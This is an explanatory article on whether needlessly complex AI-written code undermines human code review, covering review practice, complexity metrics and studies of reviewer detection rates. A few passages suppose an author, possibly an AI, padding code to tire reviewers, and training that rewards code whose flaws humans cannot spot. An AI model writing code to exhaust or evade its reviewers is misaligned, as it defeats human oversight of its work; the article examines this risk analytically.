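# Unnecessary complexity in AI-written code and human code review

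## Code review, AI-written code and the worry about complexity

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before the project accepts it. Software teams do this partly to catch flaws, meaning code that behaves wrongly or insecurely. AI systems now write much of the code that people review, and some engineers and researchers doubt that human reviewers can still do the job. One worry is that AI systems may write code that is longer, more scattered or more tangled than its task requires, and that reviewers may miss flaws because of it. Extra size, branching, layering or duplication is unnecessary complexity when an author could remove it without changing what the code must do.

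### How a change goes through review

Code review descends from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan set out in 1976. Participants prepared in advance, met in one room and went through the code in assigned roles. Inspections found flaws, but they were slow and cumbersome, and most organisations have moved to a lighter form. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), a study of the practice at Google, describes this form as informal and tool-based. Reviewers don't have to meet, and they look at changes to the code instead of the whole program.

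Suppose a developer wants an online shop to accept discount codes. She edits three files in her own copy of the program and submits the edits together as one change, which many projects call a pull request. She picks a reviewer, or the review tool suggests one. The reviewer opens a display that compares the old and new lines and comments on particular lines, perhaps saying that a name is confusing or asking what happens when a code has expired. The developer replies, edits and submits again. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, call each such pass a review round. One round is enough if the reviewer has no objections, but the number of rounds has no upper limit. At the end, the change goes into the shared code or somebody drops it.

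Teams differ a good deal in how strictly they review code. At Google, one reviewer is usually enough, and when Sadowski and colleagues wrote, more than 25,000 developers there were making over 20,000 changes each workday. Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to do code review and found only two that required it for every change. One of them, GROMACS, a package for simulating molecules, wanted at least two reviewers. In the other, ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, reviewers read changes after they had entered the main line of development.

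Review also takes a lot of working time. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a short paper from Microsoft, puts the average at six hours a week per developer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026, in which the median respondent reported six to ten hours a week.

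### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of their review comments. Finding defects was the main motive for review, but defects took up less of the reviews than people expected. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept team members aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions to problems.

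Google introduced code review for a different reason. The early employee who introduced it told Sadowski and colleagues that it was meant to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. The company was moving from a research codebase, which suited quick prototypes, to one that many people would maintain for years. On this view, needless complexity is itself a fault, and a reviewer who cannot follow a change has good grounds to send it back. The worry about AI-written code therefore assumes that reviewers often do not send such changes back, either because they are short of time or because they mistakenly believe they understand them.

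AI has already shifted the balance among these purposes. Newman and colleagues asked 322 of their respondents about this, and 71% agreed that their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Half said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways of coding, and 28% disagreed. In interviews, developers gave two kinds of reason for the move to higher-level concerns. AI tools remove many small faults before a person looks at the code, which leaves reviewers more attention for design. But there is also more code to review, and some reviewers focus on design because they no longer have time to read the code line by line.

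### What reviews lead to, and why that is not a detection rate

Beller and colleagues studied how review changes code by comparing what authors first submitted with what the projects ended up with. Earlier researchers had counted comments, but an author can ignore a comment or fix something that no reviewer mentioned. The team sorted more than 1,400 differences by hand into functional changes, which alter what the program does, for example by adding a missing check, and maintainability changes, which leave the behaviour alone and make the code easier to read or modify later.

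About three quarters of the changes concerned maintainability. The share was 69% in the GROMACS sample and 75% and 81% in two samples from ConQAT, and earlier research on industrial and university code found the same 75:25 split between maintainability and functional changes. The functional share may be overstated, since the researchers counted a change as functional whenever it fitted both categories. Much of the maintainability work was modest, such as edits to code comments (about 20% of all changes) and to names in the code (about 10%). To get a needless layer removed, a reviewer would have to ask for restructuring, which is harder because it takes a deep understanding of the system.

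The Microsoft figures support the same conclusion. Czerwonka and colleagues titled their paper "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs" because they found that only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicated a possible defect, let alone one serious enough to block the change, while at least half concerned long-term maintainability.

The title claims more than the Microsoft figure supports. A detection rate is the share of the flaws in a change that reviewers find, so calculating it requires knowing how many flaws there were. The Microsoft figure is instead the share of review comments that identify flaws. Suppose reviewers leave 100 comments on a month's changes and 15 of them identify real flaws. If the changes contained 20 flaws, the reviewers found 75% of them, but if the changes contained 150, they found only 10%. The share of comments about flaws is 15% in both cases. That share would fall if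 the reviewers commented more on names but found as many flaws as before.

*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post replying to the Microsoft paper, uses smoking to show that a small share of one total can be a large share of another. Only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, yet smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancers. The post then suggests that if each review had four comments, more than half of the reviews would have included at least one about a defect. That is slightly too high if such comments fall at random (1 − 0.85⁴ is about 48%), and a share of reviews doesn't show how many flaws reviewers missed. The post does cite a figure for the share of defects found, from a 2003 book on software development, which says that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time.

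The three-quarters figure has the same limitation. Beller and colleagues counted edits, and a flaw that nobody noticed leads to no edit. Their data would look identical if reviewers had caught every functional flaw in GROMACS or only a tenth of them. To measure the detection rate, researchers usually add flaws to the code themselves (seeded flaws) and count how many the reviewers find, or they wait for missed flaws to surface and trace them back. Both methods have problems, but their denominator includes flaws that reviewers missed.

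### How much code AI writes

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, stated in its stock-market listing prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average amount of code per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of edits. The prospectus also does not disclose how much of the code reaches users without a person changing it.

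Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier in 2026, gives a lower but more clearly defined figure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that the company merged into its production code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That is probably an underestimate, because the company cannot trace every line to its author and the remainder includes files that other software generated. A company that builds a coding AI is presumably near the top of the range, so neither number represents the whole industry. But Anthropic is an example of how work changes where AI use is heaviest. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of typing it, and the company reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

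People disagree sharply about whether humans should review AI-written code, and Newman and colleagues describe the two extremes. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and from Debian, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, require a human to review every change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) sides with the first camp. It argues that people who review agent-written code end up approving it without real scrutiny, because the code looks correct, the tests pass, and careful review takes more effort than anyone can spare. It proposes that an independent AI agent review the code and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

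In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) notes that teams use a single review step as a quality gate, a security check and a way to mentor and share knowledge. She thinks most of this would work better earlier, when people design and write the code together. She would keep human review for exceptions, such as a fundamental change of architecture or a change that crosses a sensitive security boundary.

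Both proposals concern who should do the work of reading a change, or when, and treat the amount of work as more or less fixed. But that amount also depends on the code. If AI systems write much more code than a task needs, a third option is to ask them to write less, so that people could still check the result. Whether that would work depends on how complexity hinders reviewers.

### Exhausting review and evading it

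Discussions of the subject tend to confuse exhausting review with evading it. Exhausting review means using up reviewers' time or attention so that they read less of the code carefully. For example, a reviewer reads a dozen files of a forty-file change properly and skims the rest, and the flaw is in a file she skimmed. Evading review means that a reviewer reads the code but misses the flaw. For example, she reads all twelve lines of a change meant to give free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and does not notice that the code tests for more than 50.

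A second reviewer or more time might well have prevented the failure in the forty-file change. Neither would necessarily help with the delivery rule, where a test with an order of exactly 50 euros would help more. Complexity could plausibly contribute to both kinds of failure, since a long change tires reviewers and tangled code can mislead even an alert one. But the delivery example has almost no complexity, so a limit on complexity would not have caught the error.

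The word "evading" suggests a motive, but complexity can hamper a reviewer without the author intending it. For example, an AI model might write a new function for formatting dates because it never looked for the project's existing one, which gives the reviewer more to read. An author, human or AI, could also add the same function deliberately to wear the reviewer down. The two changes could be identical, so a change's complexity is weak evidence of the author's intent. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy, because a careless author will probably follow a rule against duplication, while one who wants to tire the reviewer has a reason to look for a way around it.

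### The argument in five premises

The case for treating unnecessary complexity as a threat to code review, and simpler code as the remedy, rests on five claims.

1. Reviewers find a smaller share of the flaws in a change as its complexity rises.
2. AI-written code carries complexity that its task does not need.
3. The volume of AI-written code leaves reviewers less time for each change.
4. Training can favour code that is hard to check.
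5. Removing the excess complexity would restore the share of flaws that reviewers find.

Premises 1 and 2 are the core of the argument. If both are true, unnecessary complexity lets flaws through even when the reviewer has all the time she wants. Premise 3 could be true even of simple code, if there were enough of it. It belongs in the argument because padding makes every change take longer to read, which makes a shortage of time worse.

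Premise 4 is about where the complexity comes from and whether to expect more of it. Developers train many AI models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards outputs that people rate highly. People rate code highly when it looks good to them, but that can include code in which they could not have spotted a mistake. If training rewards such code, better models alone may not fix the problem; otherwise, the excess complexity may be a temporary weakness of particular models.

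Proposals for limits and simplicity rules depend on premise 5, which does not follow from premise 1. Changes are often complex because the task is hard, and hard tasks produce flaws that are difficult to see however the author writes the code. Reviewers could therefore do worse on complex changes, yet do no better if someone removed the unnecessary complexity. To support premise 5, a study would have to compare how well reviewers find the same flaws in two versions of a change, one with the unnecessary complexity and one without it.

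## What complexity in code is and when it is unnecessary

Researchers must define "simpler" before they can compare a code change with a simpler version. Code can be complex in its size, branching, nesting, scatter, redundancy or style, and a rewrite often reduces one kind of complexity while increasing another.

### Six kinds of complexity

Size is the amount of code, which programmers usually count in lines. Branching is the number of points where a program can take more than one path, such as an `if` or a loop. Nesting is how deeply those points sit inside one another. Three conditions in a row contain as much branching as three nested conditions, but a reader at the innermost nested condition must keep the outer two in mind.

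Scatter is the spread of one task's code over many functions or files, so the reader has to jump around to follow it. In *A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension*, Peitek (2022) tracked the eyes of novice and intermediate programmers as they read Java programs of up to 30 lines. Their eyes made longer vertical movements when the order of execution jumped around the text more. Those programs also tended to be more complex in other ways, so Peitek could not isolate the effect of the jumping. All the programs were also much smaller than a change spread over forty files.

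Redundancy is new code that does what code already in the project does, such as a second function for formatting dates. It differs from repetition inside a single function. Peitek cites work by Jbara and Feitelson showing that complexity metrics miss how much easier repeated constructs are to understand, presumably because a reader who has worked out one of ten similar lines can skim the other nine. A second date function may be just as easy to read, but a reviewer who has never seen the existing one cannot tell from the change alone that the new one is redundant.

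Unfamiliar style covers constructs, names and libraries that a particular reader doesn't know. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of four short lines with clear names that fetch a website's cookies and attach them to a request. A reader new to the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookies might fail or return nothing. Familiarity depends on the reader as well as the code, but *GazePrinter* (2026) points out that the usual metrics look only at the code, so a function's score stays the same however well the programmer comes to know it.

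### The main metrics

Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. To calculate it, one draws a function as a graph in which each node is a block of statements that always run together and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. For one connected piece of code with E edges and N nodes, the cyclomatic complexity is

V(G) = E − N + 2

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the code. For an ordinary function, it equals the number of decision points plus one, which is how most people count it by hand. For a program with several separate functions, it is the sum of their values.

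SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 because cyclomatic complexity ignores nesting. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, summarise its three rules:

1. Add nothing for structures that condense several statements into one, such as a function declaration.
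2. Add one for each break in the straight line of execution, such as a loop, a condition, a block that catches errors, a sequence of logical operators or a function that calls itself.
3. Add a further one for each level of nesting around a loop or condition.

Three conditions in a row have a cognitive complexity of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and three nested conditions have a cognitive complexity of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. For a `switch`, which picks one of several cases, cyclomatic complexity rises with every case, while cognitive complexity adds one for the whole structure.

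Maurice Halstead's metrics, from the 1970s, measure vocabulary rather than branching. They count operators (such as `+` or `if`) and operands (names and values). If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ are their total occurrences, then volume is (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂), difficulty is (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂), and effort is volume times difficulty. A newer metric, DepDegree, measures data flow by counting, for each use of a variable, the earlier assignments that could have supplied its value.

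None of these formulas takes into account what the code has to do. A cyclomatic complexity of 12 could be the minimum for implementing a complicated tax rule, or four times the minimum for a simple one.

### A delivery fee, written twice

Suppose an online shop charges 10 euros for express delivery. Standard delivery costs 5 euros, or nothing on orders of 50 euros or more. In the programming language Python, a plain version looks like this:

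```python
def delivery_fee(total, express):
    if express:
        return 10
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The graph of this function has six nodes: two conditions, three `return` statements and a common exit. Two edges leave each condition and one leaves each `return`, which makes seven. The cyclomatic complexity is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3, one path for each possible fee.

The next version charges exactly the same fees, but it turns each rule into an object and adds a calculator that tries the rules in order:

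```python
class ExpressRule:
    def applies(self, total, express):
        return express

    def fee(self):
        return 10

class FreeRule:
    def applies(self, total, express):
        return total >= 50

    def fee(self):
        return 0

class StandardRule:
    def applies(self, total, express):
        return True

    def fee(self):
        return 5

class FeeCalculator:
    def __init__(self):
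        self.rules = [ExpressRule(), FreeRule(), StandardRule()]

    def calculate(self, total, express):
        for rule in self.rules:
            if rule.applies(total, express):
                return rule.fee()

def delivery_fee(total, express):
    return FeeCalculator().calculate(total, express)
```

Neither version contains a flaw. Their scores are as follows.

| Measure | Plain version | Layered version |
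|---|---|---|
| Lines, leaving out blank ones | 6 | 24 |
| Functions | 1 | 9 |
| Decision points | 2 | 2 |
| Cyclomatic complexity of the highest-scoring function | 3 | 3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, all functions added together | 3 | 11 |
| Cognitive complexity, all functions added together | 2 | 3 |

The layered version is four times as long but has no more decision points, and its highest-scoring function scores the same as the plain version. A tool that checks each function's cyclomatic complexity separately would therefore show no difference. The layered version's total is higher, at 11, only because each of its nine functions adds at least one. Splitting any long function into useful pieces would raise the total in the same way.

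The layered version is longer than the plain one, and its logic is more spread out. To work out the fee for a standard order of 30 euros, a reader of the plain version checks two conditions in one place, while a reader of the layered version has to follow seven of its nine functions and notice that the order of the list matters, because `StandardRule` accepts everything.

### When a metric and its readers disagree

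In the fee example, the metrics barely reflect a difference that most readers would feel. They can also rank two functions in the wrong order. *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics* (Hao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2023) recorded the brain activity of 27 programmers with scalp electrodes (EEG) while they tried to understand three Java programs. The researchers used the recordings to calculate mental effort relative to that of reading ordinary prose.

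One function counted how many numbers in a list fell within a given range. It scored 5 on both cyclomatic and cognitive complexity. Another function turned a string of digits into a list of numbers in reverse order and stopped with an error if it met any other character. It scored 4 on both metrics but took much more effort, at 25.5 on the researchers' scale compared with 14.4 for the counting function. The gap was wider among the proficient programmers, at 28.8 compared with 13.3.

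Hao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the data a reader has to hold in mind, calls to library code and the meaning of the algorithm, none of which either metric counts. Much of the difficulty probably comes from one line without a branch, which converts a character to a number and calculates its position from the far end of the list. Halstead's effort metric, which does count operands, ranked the two functions correctly (about 9,650 against 4,560).

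The comparison is imperfect because the digit function belonged to a longer program that most participants did not fully understand, and they may have kept returning to it while trying to understand the rest. The metrics also did reasonably well overall. Among the experiment's six functions, this was the only pair they ranked in the wrong order. They scored two other functions equally, each with a cyclomatic complexity of 1, although the measured effort was 7.6 for one and 2.3 for the other.

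### How well metrics predict understanding

Scalabrino and colleagues ran a much broader test of 121 metrics covering the code, its documentation and the developer's experience. They took 50 Java functions of 30 to 70 lines from ten real systems and recruited 63 people, 13 of them professional developers and most of the rest students. Each person tried to understand up to eight functions, which produced 444 evaluations. When participants said they understood a function, the researchers hid it and asked what a name in it meant, what a call to the project's own code was for, and what an outside component was for.

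No metric predicted understanding well. The strongest correlation was about 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 73 metrics left after the researchers dropped near-duplicates, 51 had no correlation above 0.1 with any measure of understanding. Combining metrics helped a little, but the best model was still wrong in a third of the cases. Understanding varied slightly more between developers reading the same function than between functions read by the same developer.

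Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. They claimed to understand about 69% of the functions, but in about 20% of all evaluations they made that claim and then got at most one of the three questions right. A reviewer who made the same mistake would approve a change while sincerely believing they understood it.

The result counts against metrics, though perhaps less than it seems to. The researchers asked questions such as what the abbreviation "CMS" stands for, and a count of branches can hardly predict whether a reader knows that. They also left out very short and very long functions, so size had less chance to matter.

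Muñoz Barón and colleagues got a more favourable result for cognitive complexity when they pooled data from ten earlier experiments, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. Cognitive complexity correlated at 0.54 with the time people took and at −0.29 with their ratings of how easy the code was. Its correlation with correct answers was only −0.13. In individual experiments that correlation ranged from −0.52 to 0.57, so in some of them people answered more accurately on code with higher complexity scores. The correlation with brain activity was zero, but that figure comes from one experiment with 12 pieces of code.

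Part of the gap between these two studies is statistical. Scalabrino and colleagues correlated metrics with individual evaluations, which vary a lot from person to person. Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged over everyone who had read a piece of code, which removes most of that variation. They also reported a different kind of correlation coefficient, on which 0.16 would be about 0.25. A metric can therefore predict fairly well which code takes people longer on average and still be nearly useless for telling whether a particular reviewer has understood a particular function.

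Muñoz Barón and colleagues plausibly suggest that the link between complexity and correct answers is weak because readers make up for harder code by spending longer on it. If so, complexity mainly slows readers down when they have enough time. Readers in a hurry would presumably make more mistakes.

A brain-imaging experiment fits that reading. In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021) put 19 student programmers in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow. The students had at most 60 seconds to work out what each of 16 short programs would print. According to the full results in Peitek's dissertation, the number of lines correlated at −0.46 with correct answers but only 0.22 with time. Halstead's metric and DepDegree had a similar pattern. The time limit may be why difficulty showed up more in wrong answers than in slow ones, but the experiment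 had no group without a limit for comparison.

Cyclomatic complexity did worst of the four main metrics, with correlations of −0.09 with correct answers and 0.06 with time, and essentially none with mental effort in the scanner. Cognitive complexity did better, but its correlations with brain activity were small at best. The researchers had to fit every program on one screen, and cyclomatic complexity ranged only from 3 to 8. SonarQube, SonarSource's checking tool, warns only about functions that score above 10. The experiment is good evidence that small differences in branching don't matter much, but it didn't test whether a function with thirty branches is harder to understand than one with three.

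After the scan, the participants sorted the programs into piles by complexity. This ordering correlated more strongly with correct answers (−0.77) than any of the four metrics did. But the participants had already tried to solve the programs by then and probably knew which ones they had failed to solve.

All of these results depend on how researchers measure understanding. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 common measures. Five senior engineers ranked eight Java functions by difficulty over three rounds of anonymous discussion and reached close but not complete agreement. Then 44 students worked on the same functions, and the researchers compared each measure with the engineers' ranking. The time students took to work out a function's output matched the ranking best. Ratings on a fixed scale matched it weakly, and questions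 about syntax, such as how many loops the code contains, hardly matched it at all.

With only eight functions, the exact order of the 14 measures could easily change if the study were repeated. But the finding makes the 0.54 correlation with time more convincing, because time looks like one of the better measures. It may also help explain why pile-sorting worked so well in the fMRI experiment, since people compare programs with one another when they sort them, and they do this more consistently than they rate programs out of five.

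Time is also a flawed measure, because people can stop trying to understand code while still looking at it. Hao and colleagues found that some participants did this with a hard program. One read carefully for about 220 seconds, then let their eyes wander over the code for the rest of the ten minutes. *NRevisit* (2025) describes a different measure, the number of times a reader returns to each region of the code. In an experiment with 35 programmers, this count had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with mental effort measured by EEG. That is far better than any metric based on the code alone, but someone has to read the code before the count can be calculated.

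Code can also confuse readers through patterns too small for most metrics to detect. Gopstein and colleagues collected candidate patterns from sources such as the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants compete to write baffling programs, and asked programmers to work out by hand what short snippets would do. As *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) explains, they counted a reader as confused when her interpretation differed from what the language specifies. They called the patterns that reliably caused this "atoms of confusion".

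One kind is a misleadingly placed increment. In C, `y = x++` gives `y` the old value of `x` and then adds one to `x`, but a hasty reader may think `y` gets the new value. Writing the two steps on separate lines makes the code longer but clearer, and its cyclomatic complexity stays at 1. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reports that researchers have found similar effects in Python. It also cites a survey in which most programmers recognised certain patterns as confusing but were often reluctant to rewrite code that already worked.

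These patterns may also matter outside the laboratory. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* reports that bug fixes were 1.25 times as likely as other changes to remove an atom of confusion. The association is modest and doesn't establish that the atoms caused the bugs, since a programmer who fixes a bug often tidies the lines around it.

Recent work gives little reason to expect a better formula to solve the problem. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) summarises a study by Lavazza (2023) and two co-authors in which every metric correlated with how understandable the code was, but predictions from the metrics alone were off by around 30%. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions and found that complexity metrics provided little information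 once they controlled for size. For many purposes, counting lines may work nearly as well as a more elaborate metric.

### Deciding what is unnecessary

Complexity in code is unnecessary if a simpler version would meet the same requirements. Almost any edit changes something about how a program behaves, such as its memory use or the wording of an error message, but most of those things are not requirements. If the fee function only has to handle the three delivery prices, the layers in its longer version are unnecessary, because the six-line version meets every requirement. Necessity is harder to judge for four kinds of code.

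Error handling often looks removable because it only matters when something fails. Suppose the shop looks up its delivery prices on a carrier's website, and ten lines deal with the website being down. Without them, the program would behave the same while the website is up, and it would probably pass its tests, since many test suites never simulate the failure. But a shop that has to take orders during an outage needs those lines. Improta and colleagues warn that code which omits error handling and edge cases "fails in ways unit tests do not catch". Error handling can still be excessive, for example if five layers each catch the same error and pass it on unchanged.

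A defensive check guards against something that should not happen. For example, the plain fee function charges 5 euros for standard delivery on an order total of −20, and a check that rejects negative totals would raise its cyclomatic complexity from 3 to 4. The check is probably necessary if a negative total can reach the function, because it then changes what happens. If the checkout page already rejects such totals, the check currently has no effect. A team might still reasonably want it in case someone later calls the function from elsewhere, and a second barrier may be an explicit requirement where security is at stake. Without such a requirement, a check that no input can trigger is unnecessary by the definition, though it adds little complexity.

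Programmers usually defend code like the layered fee calculator by saying that its generality will be useful later. If the shop adds a rule for heavy parcels, the programmer can add a class to the list, but in the plain version she can just add another `if`. The layers would be justified if the shop's staff had to switch rules on and off without a programmer, and in that case the requirement should include this. If nobody has asked for it, the author is guessing at a future need, and every reader has to work through the extra code in the meantime. Some of these guesses turn out to be right, so a reviewer can fairly call the layers unnecessary now and still agree to keep them.

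Performance code gives the same results as simpler code, only faster. For example, a program might store results it has already calculated, which means the reader has to check that they never go out of date. Whether this is necessary depends on how fast the program must be and how fast the simpler version is. Storing delivery fees would be pointless because calculating one takes two comparisons, but storing results could be essential in a route planner that has to answer within a second. The author can usually find out whether it is necessary by timing both versions.

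In all four cases, the answer depends on comparison with a reference point. Arvan and colleagues similarly hold that one piece of code can be easier to understand than another, but that a piece of code has no meaningful score on its own. For unnecessary complexity, the natural reference point is a simpler program that passes the same tests, which anyone who claims that a change is needlessly complex can try to write.

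A simpler program that does the same job proves that at least some of the original's complexity was unnecessary, and the difference between the two is the minimum excess. The six-line fee function proves that at least 18 of the longer version's 24 lines were unnecessary. Failing to find a simpler program proves much less, because someone might still find one later. No general procedure can resolve the question either, because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike.

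The comparison is reliable only if the tests cover everything the code must do, including what happens when something fails and, where speed matters, how long it takes. If the shop's tests didn't cover express delivery, a version without the express rule would pass them all, and the rule would wrongly look unnecessary.

The person making the comparison must also say which kind of complexity has gone down. The body of the fee function fits on a single line:

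```python
return 10 if express else 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

That cuts the function from six lines to two. Cyclomatic complexity stays at 3, but cognitive complexity rises from 2 to 3 because one condition is now nested inside another. Many reviewers would rather read the six-line version, even though four of its lines are unnecessary by line count.

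## How the size and spread of a change affect what reviewers find

The first premise is that reviewers find a smaller share of the flaws in a more complex change. Researchers have tested it with seeded flaws, which they plant in the code themselves, and with flaws that surfaced after review. Seeded flaws give an exact detection rate, but the rate depends on which flaws the researchers chose, since misspelled messages are much easier to spot than timing errors. In these seeded-flaw studies, reviewers usually work alone on a program they have never seen, which contains far more flaws than ordinary code.

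Tracing later bug fixes back to approved changes covers real reviews in huge numbers, but it leaves out any flaw that nobody has run into yet. On its own it also doesn't produce a detection rate, because

flaws that escape = flaws present × (1 − detection rate)

and a project's history contains only the left-hand side. Four flaws escape from a change with 10 flaws and a detection rate of 60%, and four also escape from a change with 20 flaws and a detection rate of 80%. If large changes lead to more bug fixes later, their reviewers may have done worse, or the changes may simply have had more flaws in them.

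### The Cisco study and the 200-line limit

The advice to review at most 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Fifty developers on three continents reviewed every change to the company's teleconferencing software, MeetingPlace, before it entered the shared code. Smart Bear, which sold the review tool they used, analysed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines and summarised the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Reviewers found far fewer flaws per 1,000 lines in reviews of more than 200 lines. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum, and that reviewers should read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stop after about an hour.

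*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about the full study, describes how Smart Bear counted the flaws. The company considered the flaw records in its own database unreliable, so it picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. It defined a flaw as any code change that would not have happened without the review, which presumably includes giving a variable a better name. Reviewers found no flaws in 61% of these reviews, and the average was 32 flaws per 1,000 lines.

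Smart Bear measured reviewers' effectiveness by the flaws they found per 1,000 lines. That works only if large and small changes start with the same number of flaws per line, and nobody knew how many flaws the MeetingPlace changes contained. This table uses invented numbers to show why that assumption matters.

| Invented example | Flaws present | Flaws found | Found per 1,000 lines | Detection rate |
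|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-line change | 6 | 4 | 20 | 67% |
| 1,000-line change with as many flaws per line | 30 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| 1,000-line change with half as many flaws per line | 15 | 10 | 10 | 67% |

Reviewers found half as many flaws per line in both large changes, but they did worse on only one of them. Large changes may well have fewer flaws per line in practice, because they often include code that the author only moved or renamed.

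Smart Bear interpreted low density in two opposite ways. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any flaws in those changes. Here the company concluded that these authors had already found and fixed their own mistakes, leaving few for the reviewers. It read 300 of the annotated reviews to check that the reviewers still argued and asked questions. The blogger suspected instead that the explanations had made reviewers less critical. Either way, Smart Bear accepted that a low density can mean there was little to find, which could also be true of the large changes.

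The study's findings about speed also fit poorly with its findings about size. Density is flaws found per hour divided by lines read per hour. According to the blog post, reviewers found flaws at a roughly constant hourly rate whatever the size of the review (94% of reviews had fewer than 20 an hour), and their reading speed had no clear relation to size. If both were true, density could hardly depend on size. Part of the explanation may be that density is erratic for small reviews, since a single flaw in a 20-line change counts as 50 per 1,000 lines.

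The advice may still be sensible. A reviewer who finds about 15 flaws an hour and tires after an hour will miss most of the flaws in a change that contains 60. But the Cisco data can't show that detection starts to fall at 200 lines, or how much it falls.

### An experiment with known flaws

The best evidence on size comes from *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019). The researchers took three real changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor, and added flaws to the few already there. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed a small change and then two larger ones in a browser, with no time limit. None of them had contributed to jEdit.

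| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown to the reviewer | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity of the functions shown | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Flaws present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Flaws found, on average | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.50 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Flaws found per 1,000 lines | 57 | 6 | 15 |
| Average time, in minutes | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |

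The detection rate fell from 59% to 35%. The density of flaws found fell far more, from 57 to 6 in change A, mostly because the researchers had put many more flaws per line into the small change. Density was more than twice as high in change B as in change A, although reviewers found the same share of the flaws in both. Anyone who had only the densities, as Smart Bear did, would have overestimated the effect of size and wrongly concluded that reviewers did better on B than on A.

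The three changes contained different flaws, so the detection rate may have dropped only because the flaws in the large changes were harder to find. To control for this, Baum and colleagues compared one kind of flaw across changes: a call that passes two arguments in the wrong order, such as a column's new position where the function expects the old one. Reviewers found the swap in the small change 76% of the time. Change A contained two such swaps, and participants who reviewed it as their first large change found one 36% of the time and the other 32% of the time.

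Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the result. The small review always came first, when participants were freshest, but those who reviewed change A last found the two swaps about as often (40% and 32%). Participants were also new to the program and the review tool during the small review, which should have made it harder.

Dropouts are a more awkward problem. Ninety-two people submitted the small review, but 24 dropped out during the first large review and another 13 during the second. Those who left had done worse on the small review than those who stayed, and the 35% describes only the people who finished. At work, a reviewer who loses patience with a large change may approve it without reading the rest.

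The participants also read the large changes much faster. From the averages in the table, they spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, 7 on change B and 3 on change A, which consisted largely of moved code. Participants who spent longer on the three reviews found more flaws, roughly one extra for every 15 minutes. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded people or whether people put less effort into reviewing them. More time or another reviewer would recover some of the missed flaws if the problem was effort, but extra time might help less if it was overload.

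The absolute rates depend heavily on who is reviewing. A later experiment on checklists used the same three changes with 67 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India, most of whom did not regularly review code. The developers found 12.5% of the flaws in the small change, 7.5% in change A and 2.4% in change B. Some worked without help, some had a checklist, and some had a guided checklist that took them through the code one function at a time. On change B, the plain checklist lowered the mental load developers reported and helped them find slightly more flaws. The guided version seemed to help only on the small change.

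On the small change, developers who reported a higher mental load found more flaws. Reviewing well takes effort, so a review that feels easy isn't necessarily a good one. However, detection rates were so low that any comparison between the groups is based on only a handful of flaws.

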